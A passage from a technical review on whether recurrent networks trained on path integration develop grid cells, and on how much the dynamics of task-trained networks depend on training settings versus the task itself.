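A grid cell is a neuron that fires whenever an animal is near any point of a triangular lattice that spans the floor. Many papers call the lattice hexagonal because each point has six nearest neighbours. Grid cells lie in the medial entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus. They are grouped into modules, and the lattices of cells in the same module have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to one another. An animal has a handful of modules, and the spacing grows by a factor of roughly 1.4 from one to the next. The hippocampus contains place cells, each of which fires at one or a few locations.

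*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) reviews the evidence that grid cells support path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's own movements. In one experiment on mice, removing a type of receptor from the brain region that contains grid cells disrupted them but spared other spatial cells, and the animals became worse at path integration. This links grid cells to path integration in animals, but it doesn't show whether a network trained on that task will develop them, which researchers have debated since 2018.

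### The first grid-like units

Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained networks of 100 tanh units to path-integrate. The networks received an animal's speed and direction as inputs and produced its x and y coordinates as two outputs over 500 time steps. Some units developed several firing fields arranged in a regular lattice, while others fired near the walls or in parallel bands.

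The grid-like units depended on the settings. Cueva and Wei saw them only when they penalised squared activity, added noise to the units, and set the speed input to zero for much of the time (90%, for example), so that the network had to hold a position despite the noise. Networks missing either the noise or the penalty had no grid-like units. The amount of noise and the initial recurrent weights mattered little.

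The shape of the grid also depended on the shape of the arena. Networks trained in square arenas developed roughly rectangular grids, while those trained in triangular or hexagonal arenas developed more triangular ones. Rats have triangular grids even in square boxes, but Cueva and Wei suggested that rats raised in a single square box might develop square grids.

Banino and colleagues, also in 2018, trained a larger gated network to report its position through simulated place cells. Their grid-like units were in a feedforward layer after the recurrent one, and dropout switched off half of that layer at random during training. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete later reported, without showing the data, that the grids disappear without dropout. Ben Sorscher and colleagues also found the units' maps no more grid-like than smoothed random noise. The usual grid score measures how well a unit's map matches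 itself after a rotation of 60 degrees, and a smooth random map with a few evenly sized blobs can score well by chance.

### How the position targets select a lattice

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019), in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, explained why the patterns were sometimes square, sometimes triangular and sometimes irregular. Their explanation starts from the outputs. Let P be a table of the target activity of every place cell at every location, G a table of the hidden units' activity at the same locations, and W the readout weights. Training then has to make

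E = ‖P − GW‖²

small. The argument runs as follows:

1. For any G, one can calculate the best readout W. One can also make the columns of G perpendicular and equally long without changing what the readout can produce. The error is then smallest when Tr(GᵀΣG) is largest, where Σ = PPᵀ records how similar the targets are at each pair of locations.
2. If the place cells cover the arena evenly, this similarity depends only on the distance between two locations. The eigenvectors of such a matrix are plane waves, which look like parallel stripes on the floor.
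3. For a single unit with activity map g, gradient steps follow dg/ds = Σg − λg, where λ keeps the map at a fixed size. Each wave grows at a rate set by its eigenvalue, so the fastest-growing waves come to dominate.
4. With Gaussian place cells, the longest waves grow fastest. The longest ones that fit in a square box run parallel to its walls, and together they make a square lattice.
5. With centre-surround place cells, which are excited at their centre and inhibited around it, waves of one intermediate length grow fastest. They can run in any direction, so the mixture is usually irregular.
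6. Requiring non-negative activity favours three waves at 60 degrees to one another, which add up to a triangular lattice.

The last step depends on the cubic term in a penalty on negative activity, which favours patterns with tall peaks and shallow troughs. Only sets of three waves whose wavevectors sum to zero contribute to this term, and three wavevectors of equal length sum to zero only if they form an equilateral triangle.

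| Pattern, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1 | Lowest value | Mean of the cubed activity |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes | −1.41 | 0 |
| Square lattice | −2.00 | 0 |
| Triangular lattice | −1.22 | 0.82 |

The triangular lattice therefore needs the smallest baseline to stay above zero. A smaller baseline is also what favoured separate units for independent variables. Any activation function that treats positive and negative inputs differently should have this effect, not just ReLU. Functions that treat them symmetrically gave square lattices in the researchers' simulations.

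Sorscher and colleagues trained three kinds of network in a simulated box 2.2 metres wide. All three developed square grids when trained on broad Gaussian targets and irregular patterns when trained on centre-surround targets. The patterns became triangular when the hidden units' activity could not go negative. One of the three was a single-layer network that compressed place-cell activity and received no velocity input. The lattice therefore does not require path integration, although Sorscher and colleagues presented their theory as an account of networks trained to path-integrate.

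Sorscher and colleagues also used the theory to show that one match with the brain came from their choice of simulation box. With Gaussian targets and many units, the simulations produced several grid spacings, and neighbouring spacings often differed by a factor of 1.4, as in the brain. The box was square with wrap-around edges, and the longest waves that fit in such a box have lengths in the ratios 1, √2 (about 1.41), 2 and so on.

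*A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2023) later extended the analysis and reported that the trained networks fitted neural recordings significantly better than hand-designed models.

### Learning rate, clipping and a network without memory

Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, trained a network similar to Banino's with high and low learning rates, and with strict and loose gradient clipping, which limits the size of the gradient in each training step. Triangular grids appeared only with a low rate and strict clipping. Four-sided grids began to appear at higher rates and became widespread when the researchers also removed the clipping.

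The pattern-formation argument doesn't account for either setting, because it describes only the optimum and very small steps towards it. If several patterns have nearly the same error, large steps could plausibly determine which one a network reaches, much as the learning rate affected whether networks used slow points or limit cycles for short-term memory. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation.

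Their other results fit the theory better. A feedforward network with no memory of earlier images also developed grid-like maps when it had to output its position through 256 place cells from a single 64 × 64 image of the room. When the place cells covered only part of the room, the velocity-driven network reached a low error but showed no apparent grid. Partial coverage breaks the assumption in step 2 that similarity depends only on distance.

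Li and colleagues concluded that grids are a general way for networks to represent space. It is equally plausible that grids appeared in networks with and without memory because both had the same kind of target. The comparison relied largely on inspecting the maps, so the concern about smoothed noise also applies.

### Eleven thousand networks

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, asked how often a network trained on path integration develops grid cells. They trained more than 11,000 networks in the same 2.2-metre box and varied these choices:

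| Choice | Values |
|---|---|
| Architecture | ordinary recurrent network and three gated ones |
| Activation function | ReLU, tanh, sigmoid, linear |
| Optimiser | plain gradient descent, Adam, RMSProp |
| Position target | Cartesian coordinates, polar coordinates, Gaussian place cells, two kinds of centre-surround place cell |
| Place-cell details | width, surround size, relative strength of centre and surround, number of fields, equal or mixed widths |
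| Other settings | loss, dropout, initial weights, L2 penalty, random seed |

A network counted as successful at path integration if its position error was below 10 centimetres. The criterion for grid cells was very lenient, since a network counted as possibly having them if a single unit had a grid score above 0.8.

Most networks learned to path-integrate, but fewer than 10% of those had any possible grid-like units. None of the networks with Cartesian, polar or Gaussian targets developed grid cells. The networks that did had a centre-surround target called a difference of softmaxes, which is one Gaussian minus a broader one, each first normalised across the place cells.

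The 10% figure depends on which settings the researchers sampled, so it is not the probability that path integration produces grid cells. They concentrated on settings that had produced grids before, so a more even sample would probably have given a lower rate. More importantly, whether grids appeared depended on the target, even though the task stayed the same.

Even with the right kind of target, networks trained with a place-cell width of 11 or 13 centimetres produced grids much less often than those trained with a width of 12 centimetres. Grid spacing increased with the width the researchers chose, and nearly every network had only one spacing, so neither the spacings nor the modules of real grid cells emerged from training.

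Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the published code of Sorscher's group used a difference of softmaxes as the training target, whereas the papers described a difference of two Gaussians of equal height. ReLU networks trained on the target described in the papers did not form grids. When Schaeffer and colleagues used differences of Gaussians whose heights closely matched the softmax version, one of 1,086 runs scored better than the softmax networks. Two more runs with the same settings but different random seeds did not.

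Schaeffer and colleagues' negative results conflict with two earlier positive ones. Sorscher and colleagues had reported square grids with Gaussian targets, but Schaeffer and colleagues found neither square nor triangular grids that stood out from smoothed noise. Cueva and Wei had obtained grid-like units with Cartesian targets, but they also used an activity penalty, noise added to the units and long periods of zero speed. Schaeffer and colleagues list none of these among their choices. Their Cartesian networks show that Cartesian targets alone are not enough to produce grid-like units, but they do not repeat Cueva and Wei's experiment.

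### Designed after the fact, or predicted?

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022) that the theory had already specified when triangular grids should appear, and that the new networks had them in exactly those cases. On this view, a narrow range of successful settings doesn't count against the theory, because it should predict when grids will be absent as well as when they will appear.

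Much of the evidence supports them. In the theory, the growth rate of a wave is the squared strength of that wave in the place-cell target. For a large arena without edges and a surround twice as wide as the centre, the rates are easy to calculate, here relative to the fastest rate for a Gaussian:

| Place-cell target | Growth rate of a uniform pattern | Fastest-growing waves | Triangular grids in Schaeffer's networks |
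|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1 | the longest, at just below 1 | no |
| Difference of softmaxes | 0 | an intermediate length, at 0.22 | yes, at suitable widths |
| Difference of equal-height Gaussians | 9 | the longest, at just below 9 | no |

The equal-height target fails because its two Gaussians cancel at the centre, so the cell is never excited and is inhibited around its field. The target's strongest component is a uniform pattern, which has no lattice, and the longest waves grow almost as fast. Intermediate wavelengths have only a small second peak, with a growth rate of 0.09. Schaeffer and colleagues used this kind of analysis to explain the failure.

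For the difference of softmaxes, the same calculation gives a lattice spacing of about 7.5 times the place cell width, or 91 centimetres for a width of 12 centimetres. So the theory also predicts that the width the researcher chooses will determine the spacing.

It explains less well why grids are fragile within the range where they should appear. Most networks with difference-of-Gaussians targets in that range did not form grids, so a suitable spectrum is necessary but not sufficient. Increasing the width from 12 to 13 centimetres raises the predicted spacing only from 91 to 98 centimetres, so it is not obvious why grids become rare. The walls may be responsible, because only certain wavelengths fit in a box of a given size. If so, the widths that work should change in a larger box, and a sweep over width and box size would show this.

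In another test in the 2022 paper, Schaeffer and colleagues made the targets more like real place cells by giving them several fields each and a mixture of widths. Position error stayed low, but the grids disappeared. This is less damaging to the theory than it first appears, because no single wavelength could dominate such a mixture. Schaeffer's summary calls the heterogeneity small, but the widths ranged from 6 centimetres to 1 metre. With a surround twice as wide as the centre, any width above about 29 centimetres would favour a lattice spacing larger than the whole arena. Several randomly placed fields of one width should, on average, leave the favoured wavelength unchanged, so testing the number of fields and the widths separately would be informative.

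The stronger objection is that the centre-surround target does not resemble real place cells, which have no inhibitory surround and vary in width and number of fields. *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023) compared two critical assumptions of the theory with recordings of place cells and found that neither was likely to be true. Dorrell and Whittington also think the unrealistic place cells are a more serious threat to the theory than the need for finely tuned settings, which they do not consider fatal because the brain could have those settings.

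The narrow range can be a prediction of the theory and still count against crediting the task with the grid cells. According to the theory, triangular patterns should be optimal if a non-negative network has to produce centre-surround targets, and the results from trained networks largely match this. But in this theory the lattice comes from the target and the activation function, so the theory cannot also support the claim that path integration produces grid cells. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) made this point in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, their answer to the reply, arguing that networks almost never learn grid-like tuning unless researchers insert it separately.

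A good fit to neural data does not establish the stronger claim. Networks of this kind had explained nearly as much of the variation in mouse entorhinal recordings as recordings from other mice did, even though few of the networks' units were grid cells. Schaeffer and colleagues suspected that the linear regression used to measure the fit gives higher scores to networks with higher-dimensional maps. They found that such networks did score better across architectures, but they describe this evidence as preliminary.

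### What path integration adds

Later models suggest that the task explains why the lattices share an orientation, though not why they form. Dorrell and Whittington note that theories based only on encoding position produce triangular maps that fall into two groups within one population, rotated by 30 degrees relative to each other, whereas real modules have a single orientation. Adding path integration to the same encoding losses aligns the lattices.

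A one-dimensional example shows why. Suppose a unit's activity is cos x. It equals 0.5 both at x = π/3 and at x = −π/3. After a step of π/6 to the right, it should be 0 in the first case and 0.87 in the second, so the old activity and the step are not enough to determine the new activity. Adding a shifted copy, sin x, solves the problem:

cos(x + d) = cos x cos d − sin x sin d

In two dimensions, shifted copies of one lattice allow a network to update its position in the same way everywhere, and these copies necessarily share an orientation. They are an inefficient way to encode position alone, because two places that produce the same response in one cell also do so in every other cell of the module.

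In an earlier model, Dorrell and colleagues built this rule into the code by requiring g(x + d) = M(d)g(x) for every position x, where M(d) is a weight matrix that depends only on the step d. Dorrell and Whittington used the rule again in 2026 to find the best non-negative code of fixed total squared activity under different conditions. With few neurons, they found:

| | Loss that rewards linear readability | Loss that rewards nonlinear readability |
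|---|---|---|
| No path integration | place cells with one field | place cells with several scattered fields |
| Path integration | one grid module | several grid modules |

A nonlinear decoder can detect combinations of active cells, so several modules together can encode far more places than a single module can. The nonlinear loss also gives no further reward for separating places that are already easy to tell apart.

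With more neurons than positions to distinguish, place cells were best in all four cases. Grid cells therefore also depend on the number of units, another setting, even when the task, the non-negativity and the loss stay the same. These results come from optimised codes, not trained recurrent networks, and the theories Dorrell and Whittington compare include their own.

Several groups have also obtained grids without centre-surround targets, which qualifies the 2022 conclusion. As Dorrell and Whittington recount, in 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues themselves trained ReLU networks whose recurrent weights changed with the animal's movement, as M(d) does. The networks had a fixed total squared activity and were trained with an activity penalty, a term that kept different places distinct and a conformal term, which makes equal steps in space produce equal changes in activity. They developed several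 aligned grid modules. Xu and colleagues obtained one module in an ordinary recurrent network with non-negative units, fixed total activity and a conformal constraint.

These models also depend on the researchers' choices. Pettersen and colleagues used a conformal loss that applies only to places within a chosen distance of each other, and this distance set the spacing of the grid, much as place-cell width did in earlier models. Their network produced a triangular pattern with an L1 activity term but not with an L2 term. Still, the new choices specify general properties of a good map rather than imitating particular cells. Different combinations of these properties lead to grids, which is better evidence for an underlying principle than any one network would be.

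### ReLU, tanh and the missing comparison

The studies disagree about the activation function. According to the paper on leakage and second-order dynamics in hippocampal replay discussed earlier, several studies, some on grid cells, found no notable difference between ReLU and tanh. But in the pattern-formation theory, the triangular lattice comes from ReLU's asymmetry, so a symmetric function such as tanh should produce square or irregular patterns.

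One possible explanation is that a tanh unit is symmetric only around zero. If the unit has a constant input of 1, adding 1 to that input raises its activity by 0.20, while subtracting 1 lowers it by 0.76. A network that can learn such constant inputs could therefore break the symmetry without ReLU. The studies may also have compared accuracy or whether spatial patterns appeared, neither of which would reveal a change from triangular to square patterns.

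The well-known grid-cell networks differ in too many ways to show how the activation function affects grid symmetry. Cueva and Wei combined tanh with Cartesian targets, noise and an activity penalty, while Sorscher and colleagues combined non-negative units with place-cell targets. One could isolate the activation function's effect by training ReLU and tanh networks on the same targets, with and without constant inputs, and scoring them for both triangular and square symmetry.

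### Path integration without the grid cells

The most direct test of whether grid cells solve the task is to remove them. Schøyen et al. and Pettersen et al. found that ordinary recurrent networks with grid cells also contain units that respond in parallel bands, and that these units seem to do the path integration. According to Dorrell and Whittington, the networks can keep track of position without the grid cells.

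Chu and colleagues (2025) explained that the networks split movement across the floor into two one-dimensional problems. For each direction, a ring of units holds a bump of activity that moves as the animal moves. Each ring follows only one direction, so its units respond in bands. The network then combines the bands into grid cells, which the encoding loss rewards.

The brain appears to use a different mechanism. Some entorhinal neurons respond to both a grid and a direction of movement, and measured connections suggest that these neurons shift activity from one grid cell to the next, as in hand-built models of path integration. None of the trained networks that Dorrell and Whittington review has reproduced this circuit. A network can thus have an aligned module of triangular grid cells and path-integrate accurately even though those cells contribute little to the path integration.

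## Which structures survive a change of settings?

Whether grid cells appeared depended on the position targets, although the networks tracked position either way. Functional clusters similarly depended on the activation function. Both structures concern how activity aligns with individual units. A network's fixed points, and the routes its state takes between them, could change less from one setting to another, because networks with very different units can share them.

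### The same fixed points behind different activity

*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) tested this on three tasks. The first was the three-bit flip-flop memory task described earlier. In the second, the network had to turn a constant input into a sine wave whose frequency depended on that input. The third was a version of context-dependent decision-making in which the network had to output the running sum of the relevant evidence instead of a choice.

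They trained networks with every combination of these settings:

| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Architecture | ordinary recurrent network and three gated ones |
| Activation function | ReLU, tanh |
| Number of units | 64, 128, 256 |
| L2 penalty on weights | 0.00001, 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 |

Each of the 96 combinations was trained with 30 random seeds, giving 2,880 networks per task, except in the sine task, where one gated architecture with ReLU units was left out because it did not train well. The learning rate and gradient clipping were tuned separately for each combination, and all the networks reached a low error.

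To compare activity, the researchers kept the main directions of variance in each network and looked for the linear transformation that made two networks' states as correlated as possible. This method, singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), ignores rotations, so the differences it detects can't come from the choice of axes alone. The networks grouped by architecture and by activation function in all three tasks. In the context task, trained ReLU networks were on average more similar to untrained ReLU networks than to trained tanh networks. A high similarity score between a model and a brain could therefore have little to do with the task.

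By contrast, the transitions between fixed points in the flip-flop task were very similar across architectures and activation functions. Maheswaranathan and colleagues turned each network into a graph with one node per fixed point. They started the network a small distance from each fixed point 100 times and weighted each edge by how often the network ended up at the other point.

The one-bit memories described earlier show how two networks can share a graph without sharing their geometry:

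| | One tanh unit that excites itself with weight 2 | Two ReLU units with constant input 1 that inhibit each other with weight −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable fixed points | −0.96 and 0.96 | (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
| Unstable fixed point | 0 | (1/3, 1/3) |
| Where the state goes after a small push from the unstable point | to one of the stable points | to one of the stable points |

The two memories have different numbers of dimensions, but their graphs match. Three independent copies of either one would have 3³ = 27 fixed points: 8 stable ones at the corners of a cube, 12 with one unstable direction, 6 with two and 1 with three. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found the eight stable points in their networks, along with saddle points with one, two or three unstable directions that steered the state from one corner to another.

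In the sine task, the networks had one fixed point for each input frequency. Each point lay in the middle of the loop that the state followed, and the frequency of the weakly unstable oscillation around it roughly matched the target. The arrangement of these points did not vary systematically with architecture or activation function.

Context-dependent integration was the exception. Every kind of network had an approximate line of fixed points in each context, but the graphs of these lines differed between ReLU and tanh networks. For this task, the researchers connected each fixed point to its nearest neighbours, so the graph depended on the spacing of the points as well as on how the dynamics linked them. Tolmachev and Engel later found that fixed points bunch together in ReLU networks and spread out evenly in tanh networks, so the graphs may differ partly because of spacing. However, a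 graph of fixed points does not show how a network blocks the irrelevant stimulus, which ReLU and tanh networks do differently.

The networks also differed in how many directions they used to integrate the evidence. Ordinary recurrent networks used a single direction with an eigenvalue of 1, while gated networks had many eigenvalues near 1 and spread the same sum over several directions.

The result covers only networks with the most common number of fixed points for their task, because the method cannot compare networks with different numbers of fixed points. The researchers discarded the others, which were fewer than 10% of the networks but were also the clearest cases of a different topology. The grid also left out activity penalties and the scale of the initial weights. In the memory networks that Qian and Pehlevan trained for their 2026 paper, a strong activity penalty made the stable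 fixed points disappear.

At least one later paper, *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), cites the finding without its qualifications, as support for the claim that networks trained on the same task converge to dynamically equivalent solutions. Maheswaranathan and colleagues wrote that the underlying structure "often appears universal" across architectures, and they reported the exception in context-dependent integration. Shared fixed points also do not imply shared wiring. Dräger (2026), in *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space*, trained tanh networks on versions of the same three tasks and removed selected couplings from their recurrent weights. The couplings that a network could lose without harm varied between tasks and between trained networks.

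### Motifs that recur across tasks

If fixed points follow from what a task requires, tasks with the same requirement should have similar fixed points. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo looked for such similarities within single networks in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*. The networks learned 15 tasks, with an input that indicated the current task, according to *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*. They reused attractors, decision boundaries and rotations in more than one task, or in more than one period of a trial. Driscoll and colleagues call these reused structures dynamical motifs.

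In one of these tasks, called MemoryPro, the network receives an angle, must hold it through a delay, and must output it when a fixation signal switches off. During the delay, the possible states form a ring of fixed points, with one position for each angle. The ring lies in directions that don't affect the output until the fixation signal ends, when it rotates into directions that do. For a task that requires the opposite angle, the network can use the same ring during the delay and change only the last step.

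In some networks, the ring may exist only while the fixation signal is on. *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations* (2026) tracked the fixed points of one trained network while varying this signal from 0 to 1. The network had a single stable fixed point at 0 and a ring near 1. A motif can therefore depend on the network's current input, so analysing the same network with a different input could miss it.

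The ring also seems less sensitive to settings than functional clusters are. Driscoll and colleagues, among others, reported fewer clusters in tanh networks. But Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, trained tanh networks on MemoryPro with four scales of initial weights and ten seeds per scale, and the networks consistently formed the ring. Each network learned only one task, so this is evidence that the ring forms reliably, but not that tasks share it. Turner and Barak compared gated and orthogonal training and found that sharing can depend on small details of the loss.

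### Different solutions under the same settings

Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Maheswaranathan and colleagues. They began with a network of two tanh units, which has only four recurrent weights. The network starts in the state (1, 0) and must be in the state (0, 1) at time 10. The loss depends only on the state at time 10.

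Training 10,000 such networks from random weights produced three kinds of solution. Some networks had a stable fixed point near the target, where the state stayed once it arrived. Others had a limit cycle that passed near the target. In a third group, the state passed through the target and then decayed to zero. The initial weights determined which kind of solution a network reached. Some solutions lay in separate regions of weight space, while others lay on one connected strip of low loss. The type of dynamics varied even along that strip.

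Turner and colleagues then trained 400 ordinary recurrent networks, with 20 to 50 units, on each of three larger tasks. In interval reproduction, a network receives a Ready pulse and, 20 to 50 steps later, a Set pulse. It has to respond after the same interval has passed again. Two networks with the same settings solved this in different ways:

- One used separate regions of its state space for the two intervals. While waiting for the Set pulse, its state moved along an almost circular path.
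- The other used a single path for both. The Ready pulse started the state along the path, and the Set pulse moved it back to an earlier point.

Both networks performed well on the trained intervals. When the Set pulse came much later than in training, the first network kept cycling, but the second reached the end of its path and responded before the pulse arrived.

In delayed discrimination, a network compares the sizes of two pulses separated by a delay. Some networks held the first pulse at slow points and others in limit cycles. The cycles did not show in the output during normal trials, but the output began to oscillate when the researchers used larger pulses and longer delays.

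The study classified all 400 networks for each task by running them for a long time with many combinations of inputs and compressing the resulting paths into small graphs. Unlike a graph of fixed points, these graphs can also represent temporary states. Only a few distinct graphs occurred for each task, and in interval reproduction four were common. A classifier could partly predict a network's graph from its activity on ordinary trials, so recordings from an animal might give a researcher some indication of the animal's solution without testing new inputs.

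Turner and colleagues say their results are only superficially opposite to the earlier ones, and attribute the difference to the tasks and to their tests with unfamiliar inputs. The flip-flop task checks the output at every step, and the waits between pulses are unpredictable. With a 5% chance of a pulse at each step, about one wait in twenty lasts longer than 60 steps, so training penalises a memory that drifts. In delayed discrimination, the delay never exceeded 24 steps, and interval reproduction doesn't require the network to hold a constant state.

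Some structures recur across seeds even when the mechanism varies. Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, trained 20 networks that differed only in their random seed. After a brief cue, the average activity of the 100 tanh units had to oscillate in one of four frequency bands. The slowest rhythm engaged its own population of units in every network, but the way the other three shared units varied across networks.

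The networks also varied in how they switched rhythms. In some, a different group of units became active. In others, a shift in average activity changed the frequency, or the units changed their relative timing so that some rhythms cancelled out in the average. A separate population for the slowest rhythm is a fairly stable feature of this setup, but all 20 networks had the same activation function and loss, so it could depend on either.

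### Measuring solution degeneracy

The disagreement between these studies suggests asking how much networks differ and what changes that amount. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, measured solution degeneracy, the extent to which equally good networks differ, in 3,400 networks. They used four tasks: flip-flop memory, delayed discrimination, sine waves and path integration. For each condition they trained 50 tanh networks until the error fell below a fixed threshold, and then compared them at three levels:

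1. For behaviour, they doubled the length of the trial (or of the delay, in delayed discrimination) and took the standard deviation of the networks' errors.
2. For dynamics, they fitted a linear rule to each network that predicts its next state from recent ones. The distance between two networks is the difference that remains between their rules after the best possible rotation.
3. For weights, they relabelled the units of one network to match the other as closely as possible and measured the remaining difference between the recurrent weights.

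The fitted rules differed about ten times more between networks than between two halves of the data from one network, so the dynamics really did vary. Changing four factors had the following effects on degeneracy:

| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| More complex task | less | more | less |
| Richer learning | less | more | more |
| More units | less | less | less |
| Stronger L1 or low-rank penalty | less | less | less |

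Huang and colleagues made the tasks more complex by adding input and output channels. In delayed discrimination, they also tried a longer delay and an extra output for the size of the difference between the pulses. This extra output led to additional line attractors and made the networks' dynamics more alike. This supports the contravariance principle, Cao and Yamins's proposal that harder tasks have fewer solutions.

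More complex tasks also made the weights less alike and led to richer learning, in which the weights change more during training. Huang and colleagues suggest that these larger changes spread out the final weights. To test this directly, they raised a parameter γ that scales down the output, so that the network has to change more to fit the task. The dynamics became more alike and the weights less alike. Behaviour on longer trials became worse and more variable, perhaps because the networks overfitted the training trials.

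They held γ constant as they added units, to separate the effect of network size from that of richness. Larger networks usually learn more lazily, which can make their dynamics less alike. Size might also explain part of the conflict between the earlier studies, since Turner and colleagues used at most 50 units and Maheswaranathan and colleagues at least 64.

The results for weights need more caution than those for dynamics. The weight measure corrects for relabelling of units but not for the sign flips that leave a tanh network's output unchanged, so the distance between two equivalent networks can be large. L1 and low-rank penalties shrink the weights, which reduces the distance between two networks even if their weight patterns remain unrelated.

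The comparison of sizes has a similar problem, because the researchers divided the distance by the number of weights. For unrelated random matrices with the same scaling as the researchers used, the result at 256 units would be about half its value at 64 units, or less. Untrained networks would therefore show the same trend, and comparing trained networks with them would show how much of the trend comes from learning.

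The behavioural measure captures agreement between networks, not whether they learned a rule that works on longer trials, so networks that all fail equally badly have a degeneracy of zero. Similarity of activity, measured by SVCCA, did not follow the pattern of the dynamics either, which fits the earlier finding that geometry and fixed points can vary separately.

The last row of the table matters most for interpreting agreement. A harder task and a stronger penalty both made the dynamics more alike, but only the harder task changed what the network had to do. Huang and colleagues suggest that the penalties remove features irrelevant to the task. A penalty could equally steer every network towards the same solution when several would work. Either effect would increase agreement, so the degree of agreement does not show which one occurred.

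### Training networks to avoid the usual solution

Qian and Pehlevan's 2025 paper tried to find networks that solve a task without the usual structure. In context-dependent integration, their 40 standard tanh networks all formed two lines of fixed points, one for each context. The initial recurrent weights had a standard deviation of g/√N, with g ranging from 0.01, where activity before training dies away quickly, to 1.5, where random networks are typically chaotic.

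They then trained a new network with the loss

L′ = L + λS

where L is the task error and S measures how well a linear transformation of the new network's activity can reproduce the activity of a standard one. Before computing S, they removed the part of the activity that drives the output, because any two networks that solve the task have to share it. They could repeat the procedure with a third network, penalised for resembling either of the first two.

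How similar two networks appear depends on which one is used to predict the other. Suppose a new network copied the standard network's signal, with variance 1, and added irrelevant activity with variance 10,000. The standard network's activity would explain only about 0.01% of the variance in the new network, so the two would look almost unrelated. But the new network's activity could still predict the standard signal perfectly. Qian and Pehlevan penalised this second kind of prediction, so a network could not pass as different by adding irrelevant activity to the usual solution.

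The penalised networks differed from the standard ones in all three tasks:

| Task | Standard networks | First penalised network |
|---|---|---|
| Context-dependent integration | two lines of fixed points | oscillations, with no line storing the sum |
| Three-bit flip-flop | eight stable fixed points | no stable fixed points for the outputs |
| MemoryPro | a ring of fixed points | a rotating code for the angle |

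In the context task, a standard network kept its activity for the two contexts in separate regions of state space. In the penalised network, activity in the two contexts differed mainly in the shape of its trajectories, and a linear decoder identified the context less accurately. The penalised network had unstable fixed points but did not use them directly to store the running sum.

The standard networks usually performed better under the training conditions, and the penalised networks' outputs in the flip-flop task had small but visible imperfections. This could be taken as evidence that fixed points are necessary for the best performance. However, the second penalised network for context-dependent integration did somewhat better than the standard ones when the stimuli were very noisy. It also worked on longer trials, so its memory did not rely on the trained trial length.

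*Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids most of this objection. It starts from a trained network and moves the weights in directions that barely affect the output. The earlier network with two weights, whose output is a·w·x, shows the principle. At a = w = 1, raising a and lowering w by the same small amount barely changes their product. A step to a = 1.1 and w = 0.9 gives a product of 0.99. A small correction to about 1.104 and 0.905 restores it to 1, and the next step can start from there.

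In a larger network, the second derivatives of the loss identify the flat directions. Huang and colleagues recalculated these directions whenever the output error after a correction became too large. They applied the method to 64-unit tanh networks that had learned the three-bit flip-flop task and had the usual eight stable fixed points. As the weights moved in random flat directions, the eight points disappeared, but the network still performed the task.

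The new network kept each memory in its own region of state space instead of at a point. With no input, the state continued to drift, but mostly in directions that did not affect the readout, so the output stayed constant. A flip-flop network therefore needs eight distinguishable sets of states, and it must stay in each set until an input switches it to another, but none of these sets has to contain a stable fixed point.

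Two other versions of the method steered networks as far as possible from the original, one in geometry and the other in dynamics. The comparison covered 131 networks, including the original, ten trained independently and many from along these paths. All were more than 99.9% accurate. The independently trained networks lay close to the original in geometry, and the steered ones were much further away. But some alternatives were less robust. The network steered by geometry recovered less well from disturbances, and the one steered by dynamics lost its memories during long waits.

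The random walks also show a weakness in measures of similarity. The networks at the end of the walks were no further from the original network, in geometry or in fitted dynamics, than independently trained networks were from one another, yet the fixed points had disappeared. Huang and colleagues used the same kind of dynamics measure for solution degeneracy, so a low score in their study does not guarantee that networks share their fixed points.

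### Why agreement does not show necessity

Training reaches some solutions much more often than others. If 40 networks all reach the same solution, and each had the same chance of reaching another, we can be 95% confident that this chance is below about 7%. We cannot infer from this whether other solutions exist or how well they would work. Training more networks in the same way would lower the 7% limit but would not answer either question.

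Networks trained with different seeds, numbers of units or initial scales still share much of their training procedure. Gradient descent from random weights tends to find solutions with small weights and few active directions. In the simple memory tasks that Qian and Pehlevan analysed in 2026, small weights favoured a persistent state. Networks trained in the usual way can therefore all have attractors because of a shared bias towards small weights. Penalising similarity or moving along flat directions counteracts that bias, and the attractors can then disappear on the same task.

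Agreement between networks still shows that a result does not depend on the particular settings a study varied, and it helps predict what the next network trained in the same way will look like. Brains could also share the networks' bias, since connections use resources in brains too. Another solution is not necessarily a better model of the brain. In the context task, the standard networks encoded the evidence in stable linear directions, as monkey prefrontal cortex does, whereas the penalised networks did so much less consistently.

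But the solution that networks usually learn may be only one of several that a brain could use. According to Qian and Pehlevan, *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* (Pagan et al., 2025) found that a large population of networks trained on context-dependent decision-making occupied only one corner of the space of solutions compatible with neural data. If an animal's solution lies elsewhere in that space, the trained networks could all differ from it even while agreeing almost perfectly with one another.

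## How can a researcher tell a property of the task from an artefact of the settings?

Agreement among trained networks cannot separate what a task requires from what a training procedure favours, so researchers need other tests. The right test depends on what they suspect is wrong, because people call a structure an artefact for three different reasons:

| Kind of artefact | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
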